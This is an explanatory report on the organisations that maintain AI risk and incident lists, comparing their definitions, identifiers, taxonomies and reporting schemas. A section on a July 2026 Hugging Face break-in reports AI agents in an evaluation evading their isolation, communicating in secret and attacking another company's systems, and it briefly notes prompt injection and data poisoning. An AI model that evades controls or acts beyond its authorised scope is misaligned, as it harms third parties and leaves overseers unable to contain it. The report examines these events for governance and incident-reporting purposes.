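# Who maintains the shared vocabulary for AI risks and incidents, and how

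## What a shared vocabulary for AI risks consists of

A shared vocabulary for AI risks is a set of agreed terms, categories and reference numbers that lets organisations describe the harms of artificial intelligence in the same way and compare what they find. Nobody keeps a single vocabulary for the whole field. Companies, standards agencies, universities and security groups each publish lists, in their own words, of what AI systems might do wrong or what has already gone wrong. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists. They say that people in the field can use the same word for different problems, or different words for the same problem.

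Organisations that catalogue AI risks use different terms for the same chatbot error. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer suing the airline Avianca for an injured passenger, used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief citing cases the chatbot had made up. IBM's catalogue of AI risks uses the episode as its example of "hallucination". The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten worst security risks of language models. Its entry *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* uses ChatGPT's fake legal cases to illustrate "misinformation" and lists hallucination as one of several causes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such output "confabulation". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine, and puts misinformation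 in a separate category, "information integrity".

Error counts made under the OWASP, IBM and NIST headings can't be added together, because each heading covers a different set of errors. OWASP's includes false statements that come from biased or incomplete training data. IBM's covers output that is untrue to the training data or to the user's input, and NIST's extends to output that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context. These sets overlap by an unknown amount, so a sum would count some errors twice, and any single total would leave some out.

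The unit of counting also varies. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, list the Schwartz affair as one entry, *Incident 541*, and have gathered 58 reports under it. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, counts court decisions that deal with invented material, so his totals can't be converted into numbers of incidents. His count was 1,398 in early May 2026 and, according to the legal software company Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October.

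### The five parts of a vocabulary

"Vocabulary" here covers definitions, taxonomies, identifiers, records and reporting schemas. These need different kinds of upkeep, and one part of a list can be well maintained while the rest are not.

A definition fixes what a word covers. The non-profit MITRE Corporation keeps a long-running list of types of software flaw, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and its *CWE Glossary* shows how definitions are maintained. The glossary discourages "sanitization" in the names of entries because the industry uses the word in too many senses, and points writers to narrower terms such as "validation" and "filtering". It discourages "insecure" because the word doesn't indicate what the programmer did wrong. It also acknowledges that CWE itself once used "missing" inconsistently. Without this upkeep, a word's meaning can shift while the word stays the same.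 OWASP's 2025 entry defined misinformation as false or misleading output that appears credible. The 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports it, adds incomplete and unsupported information, along with the question of whether the output could sway a person, an automated workflow or an AI agent. A careful reader can allow for that change because OWASP made it in a dated edition, but if nobody maintains a list, there is no record of when a meaning changed.

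A taxonomy is a set of categories, and the relations between them, used to sort risks or incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) distinguish taxonomies that classify why an incident happened from those that classify the harm it did. They see little danger in having both, since each is used to answer a different question. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, though nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues do see a danger in taxonomies becoming outdated. If a taxonomy was built around AI techniques that predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". But if the categories change constantly, this year's figures can't be compared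 with last year's. Maintainers therefore have to revise the categories and also reclassify the old entries, a step that is easy to skip.

An identifier is a permanent label for one entry, and it should carry no information about how anyone classifies that entry. "Incident 541" meets this standard, but OWASP's labels don't, because their numbers are ranks. HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* compares the 2024 list, where "LLM09" meant "Overreliance", with the 2025 list, where it meant "Misinformation". SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order, in which ninth place belongs to "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern how applications store and look up text for a model. OWASP attaches the year to the label, so "LLM09:2025" is unambiguous, but a company policy or contract that drops the year could mean any of the three. IBM's *AI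 Risk Atlas* (2025) gives its entry on undisclosed AI-generated content the ID "atlas-non-disclosure", which repeats the risk's name. If IBM renames the risk, it must either keep an ID that contradicts the new name or break every link to the old ID.

The identifier points to a record, which contains a description, the systems affected, the dates and the references. Records go out of date as events continue. IBM warns readers that many of its press examples are still developing or have since been resolved. The reports under Incident 541 run from the first newspaper story to the court's fine against the lawyers, so a record written in the first week and never updated would not include the outcome.

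Two maintainers can also describe the same event so differently that a reader would not recognise it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from the news. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Federal Judge Bans Unverified AI-Generated Legal Filings After ChatGPT Hallucination Incident* (2023) mentions Schwartz but centres on Brantley Starr, a judge who did not hear the Avianca case but banned unverified AI text from his own courtroom. The OECD entry lists the government and the general public as the affected parties, while the AI Incident Database lists Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their client.

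A reporting schema is the list of fields that an incident report must or may fill in, set before any incident is recorded. Sidhu and colleagues compared three. The European Commission's draft form has fields for a product's registration number, serial or batch number and software version. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ask for the model's technical documentation. The OECD asks more about the setting in which people used the system and how autonomously it acted. Undefined fields cause the most problems. The Commission's form, for example, has an "end date", which could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Two honest reporters will enter different dates, and an analyst cleaning the data later cannot tell which meaning each of them used.

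### Risks, incidents, vulnerabilities and weaknesses

Lists also differ in what they are lists of.

| Kind of list | What one entry is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Something that could go wrong, whether or not it has | "Confabulation" |
| Incidents | An event in which an AI system played a part in harm (some lists add near misses) | Incident 541, the invented court cases |
| Vulnerabilities | One specific flaw in one product that an attacker can exploit | CVE-1999-0067, a flaw in the web phone-book program phf |
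| Weaknesses | A general type of flaw | CWE-89, "SQL injection", in which an attacker's input reaches a database as part of a command |

A list of risks covers events that could happen, while a list of incidents records events that already have. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, so a risk can be listed before the event has ever occurred, although NIST limited its own list of twelve to risks for which some evidence already existed. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk by an editor of the AI Incident Database, McGregor (2026) recalls how the database's founders chose the word "incidents". They rejected "accidents" and "failures" because those words leave out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" because they are not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" because they are too narrow.

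Security specialists divide flaws into weaknesses and vulnerabilities. MITRE defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. One weakness can therefore lead to many vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability can exist in a product for years without causing an incident. An incident can also happen without an obvious vulnerability. Nobody attacked anything in the Schwartz affair, and it is hard to say which flaw in which product version a vulnerability list would have recorded.

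Maintainers of AI lists often mix these terms. OWASP presents its ten entries as security risks, but in its 2025 text it calls misinformation "a core vulnerability" and uses "weaknesses" in the name of another entry. Most of the ten would be closest to weaknesses by MITRE's definitions, because they describe types of problem rather than particular flaws. The distinction matters because the kind of list determines what a count from it can show. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection, meaning input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, again ranks first in OWASP's 2026 edition. It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that security teams fight it so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count would be just as low if practitioners overrated the threat.

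Sorting past events into categories meant for future ones also causes problems. The AI Incident Database applies Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy of risks to incidents, and a machine has classified Incident 541 as "Misinformation" even though the incident's description has ChatGPT "hallucinating" cases. Sidhu and colleagues list this mismatch as an unsolved problem in the field. A category for a harm that has not yet occurred will stay empty in an incident database, and readers could easily be falsely reassured by that.

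### Two older systems to learn from

Computer security had the same problem in the 1990s. The CVE Program says that in 1998 a dozen leading organisations each had a different name for a flaw in phf that let outsiders run commands on the computer hosting it. *The Key to Information Sharing*, from the CVE Program, lists some of these names, including "http-cgi-phf" and "httpd_escshellcmd". *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) proposed a common list, which the authors' employer, MITRE, built as CVE, which now stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The first records had only a number, a short description and a reference. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), several US agencies paid for the early work, and the Department of Homeland Security has sponsored it since 2003. CVE gives each publicly known vulnerability a number,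 and MITRE's other list, CWE, classifies the types of flaw behind them. A CVE record can cite a CWE entry, so analysts can reclassify a flaw without changing its number. The comparison with AI is fair because CVE also began among rival databases whose owners had products to sell, and because it has had to grow. Its original numbers allowed for 9,999 flaws a year, and lengthening them forced changes in tools and websites that relied on the old format. The comparison is weaker where an AI harm comes from the way people use a system, since there may be no faulty component to number.

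Mann and Christey looked to the history of taxonomies in other fields, and biology has the longest one. Zoologists began writing rules for names in the 1840s, and there are now separate nomenclature codes for animals, for plants, algae and fungi, and for bacteria and their relatives the archaea. The codes set out how to form and publish a scientific name and which of two competing names is correct, normally the earlier, a rule known as priority. They tie each name to a type, which for a species is usually a preserved specimen (for bacteria, a living culture). They leave biologists to decide where one species ends and the next begins, except for viruses, where an international committee decides the classification as well as the names. The codes are a fair comparison because biologists have no common employer and still disagree about classification, yet need to know which organism a colleague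 means. The keepers of AI lists are in much the same position, except that an AI incident leaves no specimen, only news reports, court papers and company logs that outsiders may never see.

### What a steward has to do

The steward of a vocabulary is the organisation responsible for keeping it correct, current and available. It must first decide what counts as an entry, because every later statistic depends on that decision. It must then keep names stable as the classification changes, and issue identifiers itself or through organisations it authorises. Eventually two people will register the same thing under different names, or a company will deny that an entry belongs on the list, and the steward must settle the matter.

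Other lists will exist whatever the steward does, so it needs crosswalks, which are tables that show how the categories of one taxonomy correspond to those of another. Sometimes it needs to merge lists. It also has to be ready for a fork, in which people who have left or bypassed the list set up a rival. The work costs money every year and has no natural end, so the steward must find funders willing to pay for maintenance as well as for a launch. Those funders gain some influence over the list. The remaining governance questions are who appoints the steward, who can overrule it, and who takes over the records if it stops.

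## Who keeps the AI lists today

At least nine organisations keep AI lists that other people rely on, and none of them has authority over the rest. The best-known lists of risks come from a team at MIT, from NIST and from IBM. Security groups keep the lists of attacks and flaws. MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems; OWASP publishes its Top 10; and a non-profit community runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). Incidents go into the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, or the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository.

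Most of these organisations gave themselves the job. NIST is a government agency and the OECD answers to its member countries, but both publish their AI terms as guidance, which companies don't have to follow.

| List | Steward | Authority | Who edits it | How it changes | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository | MIT FutureTech, with the University of Queensland | Self-appointed | A research team, which reviews public suggestions | Numbered versions, four by December 2025 | Policymakers, auditors, companies writing their own controls |
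| Generative AI risk list; AI glossary | NIST | US agency; voluntary guidance | Staff and outside contributors | Dated documents | Companies, other standards bodies |
| AI Risk Atlas | IBM | Self-appointed | IBM staff | When IBM chooses | Users of IBM's governance software |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Self-appointed | MITRE staff, with contributors from industry | Releases with no fixed date | Security teams, standards writers |
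| Top 10 for language models | OWASP | Self-appointed | Volunteers | A new ranking about once a year | Security teams |
| AVID | Non-profit community | Self-appointed | Community contributors | Entry by entry | AI developers and auditors |
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | Self-appointed | Two editors, who review public submissions | Continuously | Researchers, product developers, journalists |
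| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Member governments; not binding | Software that reads the news | Continuously | Policymakers, researchers |
| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC | Self-appointed | Its own editors, who accept public submissions | Entry by entry | Researchers, educators, policymakers |

### Lists of risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository team keeps the longest list because it collects the entries from other published lists. According to the project's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 lists. The team added 13 lists in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine more in December 2025, for a total of 74. By March 2026, Slattery and colleagues counted 1,725 risks. Much of that rise depends on how finely the added lists divide their subject. The nine lists added in April 2025 contained about 600 categories, or 67 each, while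 the lists in the first version averaged 18. The total therefore doesn't measure how many dangers AI poses or how quickly new ones are appearing.

The total is best quoted with its date. The December announcement gives "over 1,700" risks near the top, but "over 1,600" from 65 lists further down, in a standard description that nobody had updated. The rounded additions come to about 1,870, more than the real total, perhaps because the team rounded up or removed entries between versions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project that includes the Repository, has a file asking AI assistants to check its live pages before giving exact counts, which is good advice for human readers too.

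The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists eight people on the project's core team. Anyone can suggest a change through a public form, and the team decides what to include. The Repository has no mandate, so its influence comes from others using it. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, based its set of controls partly on the Repository. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, maps real incidents to the Repository's categories. The licence lets anyone copy and adapt the data if they give credit, so a reader may find an outdated version of the MIT categories in somebody else's product.

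NIST keeps a 2024 list of twelve generative AI risks and a glossary of more than 500 terms, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*. According to the AI Incident Database's *About* page, Daniel Atherton is the glossary's lead co-author. He is also lead editor of the database, which is the main public collection of AI incidents.

IBM maintains its Risk Atlas and can rename or drop a risk without consulting anyone. A company that bases its AI policy on the Atlas makes that policy depend on a supplier's editorial choices.

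### Attacks and flaws

OWASP is plainly active, as it published a new edition of its ranking in 2026. The evidence that ATLAS is active is less direct. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which opened a NIST workshop in May, lists ATLAS among the existing resources worth examining.

AVID is much smaller, with about 40 vulnerabilities in September 2024 according to Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). It also uses "vulnerability" broadly. Its taxonomy covers ethics and performance as well as security, and MITRE's definition would exclude many such problems. AVID is still among the references in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). These mentions show that standards writers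 know ATLAS and AVID, but not how often anyone revises them. The date of the latest release is a good first check for anyone planning to depend on either.

### Incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs AIID. Its board has three voting members, and its two incident editors are Atherton and Sean McGregor, who founded the database. Anyone can submit an incident, and the organisation asks people to submit doubtful cases and let the editors decide. In September 2024, Agarwal and Nene found 759 incidents and more than 3,500 reports in the database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives totals of 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports as of March 2026.

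The AI Incident Database's leaderboard credits one person, Atherton, with 902 new incidents, well over half the collection. Anonymous contributors account for 156, and the next named person, Khoa Lam, for 93. Having one main contributor probably makes the entries more consistent, but the database would be hard to maintain if Atherton left.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts three taxonomies, and whoever contributed each one is responsible for maintaining it, according to AIID's *List of taxonomies* page. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology contributed a taxonomy of harms, Nikiforos Pittaras contributed one of technical goals, methods and failures, and the third comes from MIT. This saves AIID work, but its copies can fall behind. For example, AIID's page describes MIT's finer set as having 23 categories, but MIT counts 24. Nobody has applied any of the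 three taxonomies to the whole database, so a user who filters by category searches only the incidents that a person or program has classified.

The OECD compiles its monitor from news outlets it considers reputable. In early 2025 it planned to let the public submit incidents as well. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still described the monitor as media-based and named AIID and AIAAIC as the collections that take public submissions.

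AIID and the OECD's monitor both depend on journalism, so they are not independent checks on each other. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that news-based collections over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. If both lists show a rise in some kind of incident, reporters may simply have become more interested in it. McGregor and two members of the MIT team, Slattery and Simon Mylius, co-wrote the paper, so the people who run these lists know about the problem.

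AIAAIC has a broader remit that includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024, and it reserves its data on harms for paying members. Agarwal and Nene compared the fields in AIAAIC and AIID against a list of 26 that they thought an incident database should have. Only five were in both: the identifier, title, date, developer and deployer (the organisation using the system). AIAAIC had no separate list of affected parties, and AIID's basic record had no field for the sector or the system's name. The comparison understates what AIID records a little, because its hosted taxonomies add many more fields for incidents that someone has classified. But a researcher combining the two collections would still have to do most of the matching by reading the entries.

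Smaller lists cover single subjects. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) mentions a database of political deepfakes and another of AI lawsuits. Some lists are no longer maintained. Agarwal and Nene found that "Where in the World is AI?", a map of helpful and harmful uses of AI, had not been updated since 2021 and that its database was no longer accessible.

### How the OECD chose its reporting fields

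The OECD's reporting schema of February 2025 is the most influential attempt to standardize incident reports. Three OECD staff members, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), drafted it in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, with advice from an expert group whose co-chairs came from the European Commission, NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and a Slovenian research institute. They argued for acting early because it becomes expensive to make countries' reporting systems compatible once they have been built separately.

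The OECD's "Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents" draws on four existing sources: AIID and the OECD's AI classification scheme, product recall portal and AI incident monitor. It collects 88 criteria from them, each a piece of information that a report might contain, then sorts these into eight groups and cuts them to 29.

| Group | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (title, date, country, sources) | 14 | 9 |
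| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 88 | 29 |

The drafters kept ten criteria because each appeared in at least three of the four sources. They kept another 19 because they judged that these added essential details missing from the first ten.

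The rule for the first ten criteria was less neutral than it looks, because three of the four sources belonged to the OECD and a criterion had to appear in at least two of those three to pass. The drafters then used their own judgement to choose about two-thirds of the final schema. That isn't necessarily a fault, since counting what existing lists record would also reproduce their gaps. But the 29 fields are best understood as a negotiated choice. The expert group considered the work at four meetings in 2024, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body now joined to the OECD, approved the text that December.

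Only seven fields are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Optional fields include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it.

The schema requires so little information because Perset and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to report, and a person harmed by an automated decision may not know whose software made it. But without a date, a place or a product, an editor combining the reports later may have no reliable way to tell whether two of them describe the same event. The schema also has no field for an incident's number in another database, so a reporter who knows that AIID already has an entry can mention it only in the supporting material or the general notes.

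The OECD does not require anyone to adopt the schema. Perset and colleagues present it as a complement to national reporting systems, and national authorities may make more of the fields compulsory.

### Standards under way

Two standards bodies have taken up the OECD's fields. ETSI has got further and published two specifications in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) turns the 29 criteria into a data record that computers can exchange. It keeps the same seven criteria mandatory and adds a version number.

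The copying introduced differences. The OECD's severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", but ETSI's list of permitted values has "incident" twice and no "disaster", although Part 1 of the same standard defines the term. ETSI's list of AI tasks also leaves out "content generation", the term a reporter would naturally use for an image generator. The written text lets reporters type their own answer, but the machine-readable version has only the fixed values, so a program that enforces it would reject both "disaster" and "content generation". These are probably slips that ETSI can correct in a later version, but they show that versions of a shared schema can diverge once a second organisation maintains a copy.

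Part 1 sets up a directory rather than a database. Anyone who keeps a list, a specification or a collection of incidents can publish a short entry with its name, type, address and contact details, and others can copy the directory to their own servers. ETSI took the design from Global CVE, a decentralised system for numbering software flaws. The directory is meant to help people find the separate collections, which ETSI says do not work together and have no common way of being found. ETSI has also named a third part, for security incidents.

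The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are still drafting their standard on AI incidents, ISO/IEC 25870. The OECD presented its schema to their joint AI committee in spring 2025 and asked for an international standard based on it. *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the notice of the proposal from the British standards body BSI, described a framework for reports of incidents "that have occurred". The title now mentions only "data elements", while the draft definition of an incident has widened to include near misses.

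The project's editor, Michael Garris of MITRE, described the draft at NIST's workshop in May 2026. Garris says in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the draft had 36 data elements and would stay compatible with the OECD's 29. The drafters have also compared the draft with CVE, ATLAS, several systems for reporting faulty medical devices and consumer products, and the incident rules in European and Californian law.

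ISO's website lists *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* at stage 20.00, which means the committee has registered the project and a working group has prepared a draft. The text must still pass through a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft. Garris gives October 2027 as the target for publication.

NIST has begun work on AI incident response but has not produced a standard. The US government's AI Action Plan tasked it with bringing AI into the standards and practices of teams that respond to computer incidents. At a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data or a stolen model. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as criminal assistance, hallucinations or a chatbot that encourages self-harm.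 NIST plans separate guidance for each and says the workshop's results will inform future guidelines.

The two categories are hard to separate in some cases. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack but training an uncensored copy of a model on the original's output as misuse, though the company that owns the original might well call that theft too. If NIST writes the two sets of guidance separately, it will need a rule for such cases, or two response teams could file the same event under different headings.

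### What no steward does

No organisation issues identifiers that all the incident lists share. AIID and AVID number their entries separately. The security paper *Position* (2024) refers to entries such as 2023-V015 in AVID and 88 in AIID, and neither number leads to anything in the other database. ETSI's specification comes closest to providing a shared identifier. It defines an "AI common incident expression identifier" as a string that uniquely identifies an incident, but neither of its record formats has a field for one, and it doesn't assign anyone to issue them. The OECD's schema has no such field either.

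ISO's draft standard covers the contents of a report, but it won't settle who should maintain the shared vocabulary. Garris notes that it leaves out who should own or operate a reporting system, which events people must report, who must report them, and to whom. The standard can be useful without answering those questions.

The limited coordination among the lists depends largely on people who hold several roles. McGregor directs AIID, advises the MIT project and belongs to the OECD's network of experts. Heather Frase sits on AIID's board and also belongs to the OECD network. McGregor, Garris and MIT's Neil Thompson all spoke at NIST's workshop. These connections explain why the lists borrow from one another so readily. However, the connections give nobody the power to settle a disagreement, and they could weaken when someone changes jobs.

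McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that AIID's founders expected companies and governments to keep and share their own collections, but that after eight years this has not happened as they hoped. He blames liability more than indifference. A company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may have to give that account to the lawyers suing it. Governments, in his view, find it politically easier to collect data on security flaws than on harms that could cost powerful companies money. He therefore advises governments to start with security incidents and to label them as such. His advice fits NIST's two categories and ETSI's planned third part. It would also mean that harms that involve no attack, such as the invented court cases, would be the last to get an official list.

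The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some developers to report serious incidents to public authorities, but neither law binds the organisations that keep the lists. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the European reports go to different parts of the EU system, that nobody has to combine or publish them, and that California's law does not require public disclosure. Regulators could therefore build detailed collections that AIID and the OECD never see.

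The most ambitious recent proposal is H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026. McGregor says it attempts to define the full range of incident terms, from "vulnerability" and "hazard" to "misuse" and "catastrophe", and to set a path towards federal reporting. If enacted, it could fix those meanings for reports to US agencies, but the OECD, ISO and the European Commission could keep their own. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

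## Deciding what counts as an entry

Those who keep lists of AI incidents use different criteria for which events to include. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025. Their review of reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, suggests that differences in purpose are one likely cause. Some reporting systems are meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes, and others to help a regulator hold companies responsible. Few manage both, because a company that expects a fine is less willing to volunteer a report. A public database that punishes nobody can use a broad definition, while legislators who attach a legal duty to every incident have reason to keep theirs narrow.

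### Five definitions compared

The table sets out the main definitions, as Sidhu and colleagues give them.

| Source | Term | Do near misses count? | Which harms count | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | AI incident | Yes | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment | None |
| AIAAIC | AI incident | Yes, as "potential" harm | Any harm from a sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | None |
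| OECD | AI incident | No | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human, labour or intellectual property rights | None |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | No | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
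| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Only when a model deceives its developer and so raises catastrophic risk | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

Near misses are the hardest cases to decide. AIID accepts them, but its test is stricter than the phrase "near harm" suggests. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The rule keeps the database from filling up with such cases, but it also means nobody can use the database to find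 out how often built-in safeguards had to act.

Events that fall short of a near miss go into a separate AIID category called "issues". A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack would be an issue. The OECD calls much the same thing a "hazard". In 2024 AIID's editors wrote in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that "hazard" would probably become the standard term and that they would bring their "issues" into line with it. Two years later, their guide still uses "issues". The severity scale on the OECD's reporting form starts at "hazard", so the form accepts events that the OECD's definition of an incident excludes.

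The EU loses early warnings by leaving out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that nothing comparable is widely used for AI. But a legal duty to report near misses would require every company to decide which events qualify, and would penalize companies that decided wrongly.

The EU's four kinds of harm closely resemble the OECD's, but the Act sets a higher bar for three of them by adding words such as "serious" and "irreversible". Its definition sets no minimum severity for the fourth, a breach of fundamental rights law, so how grave the breach must be depends on the European Commission's guidance. The Act's duties start in phases, so a company should check the current timetable as well as the guidance before relying on the deadlines in the table.

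AIID's bar is much lower. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can qualify, but a service outage that only annoys people does not. A false answer from a chatbot usually doesn't count until someone acts on it. By that test, the cases ChatGPT invented for Steven Schwartz became an incident only when he filed them.

The word "alleged" in AIID's definition means that its editors record publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether each is true. They exclude an event if they judge that the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An event can pass this test even if the system was only one of several causes or its developer broke no law. An entry is therefore weaker evidence against a company than a regulator's finding would be, and AIID's totals include accusations that may not be true.

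### How New York came to use California's term

New York's legislators first wrote their own definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act tied safety incidents to death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The final version instead uses California's term, "critical safety incident," and its definition. New York made the change through a chapter amendment, a local practice in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then amend it.

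Copying a definition is a quick way to reconcile two vocabularies. No committee has to negotiate a compromise, and a developer that operates in both states can train its staff on one test. But New York also copied California's omissions, and if California amends its definition, New York's won't change until its own legislators act. Officials in the two states could also interpret the same words differently.

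New York and California also set different reporting deadlines, despite sharing a definition. New York will require a report within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), while California normally allows 15 days. A company that must report the same incident to both states will in practice work to New York's deadline.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. The definitions of an AI incident treat this event very differently, though few people would hesitate to call it one.

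| List or law | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | May record it | The agents caused harm outside the test |
| AIAAIC | May record it | The event became public and caused disruption or loss, with at least potential harm |
| OECD | May record it | Actual harm to property or a breach of rights; otherwise it is a hazard |
| EU AI Act | OpenAI must report it only if conditions are met | A listed harm, and a system that the Act covers |
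| SB 53 | OpenAI must report it only if conditions are met | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI and so raised catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Cannot apply | The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| CVE | Cannot record the event | CVE lists flaws, and could list one that the agents exploited |

AIID's rules fit the case best. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that remain inside testing and security demonstrations that harm nobody. Neither exclusion applies here, because the test reached another company's systems. The 700 attackers' actions count as one incident, because their guide treats a coordinated operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective as one.

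California's SB 53 is a much worse fit. "Loss of control" describes the event well in ordinary English, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in also fell far short of the law's threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The remaining clause, on deception, exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation tested hacking skill, so the exemption probably doesn't help OpenAI. A regulator would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get round its controls, and that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Agents that communicate when they are supposed to be isolated have evaded a control, but it is arguable whether they have deceived anyone.

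The first question under the EU's Act is whether it covers the system at all. The deadlines in the table bind providers of "high-risk" systems on the EU market, such as software for screening job applicants, and a separate duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The Next Web (2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that some lawyers argue a research exemption excludes this kind of testing from the Act. If the Act applies, OpenAI's duty would depend on what the agents did once inside. Access to personal data might breach fundamental rights law, but a break-in that damaged nothing and exposed nobody's data would probably not count as serious.

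If the agents used a flaw in publicly available software, that flaw could have its own CVE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise against numbering flaws in products that have never been publicly available, so a fault in OpenAI's private test environment normally could not have one.

All the voluntary lists can include the break-in, though the OECD's might classify it as a hazard. The laws that require disclosure may not cover it, so a regulator that relied only on mandatory reports could have no record of one of the best-known AI incidents of the year.

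### One failure, thousands of users

Once maintainers decide that something counts, they must still decide how many entries it makes. If a popular chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 5,000 people, that could be one incident, 5,000 incidents, or one for each person harmed. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, and none of the five definitions above resolves it.

CVE's rules for counting vulnerabilities tell numbering authorities to consider whether two problems are "Independently Fixable", meaning that a developer could fix one without fixing the other. If one error occurs only when another does, the two count as a single vulnerability. Products that share the same faulty code share one identifier, however many people use them, while products with similar flaws in separately written code should each get their own. If a shared specification has a flaw but can still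 be followed safely, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier, but if there is no safe way to follow it, the specification gets a single identifier.

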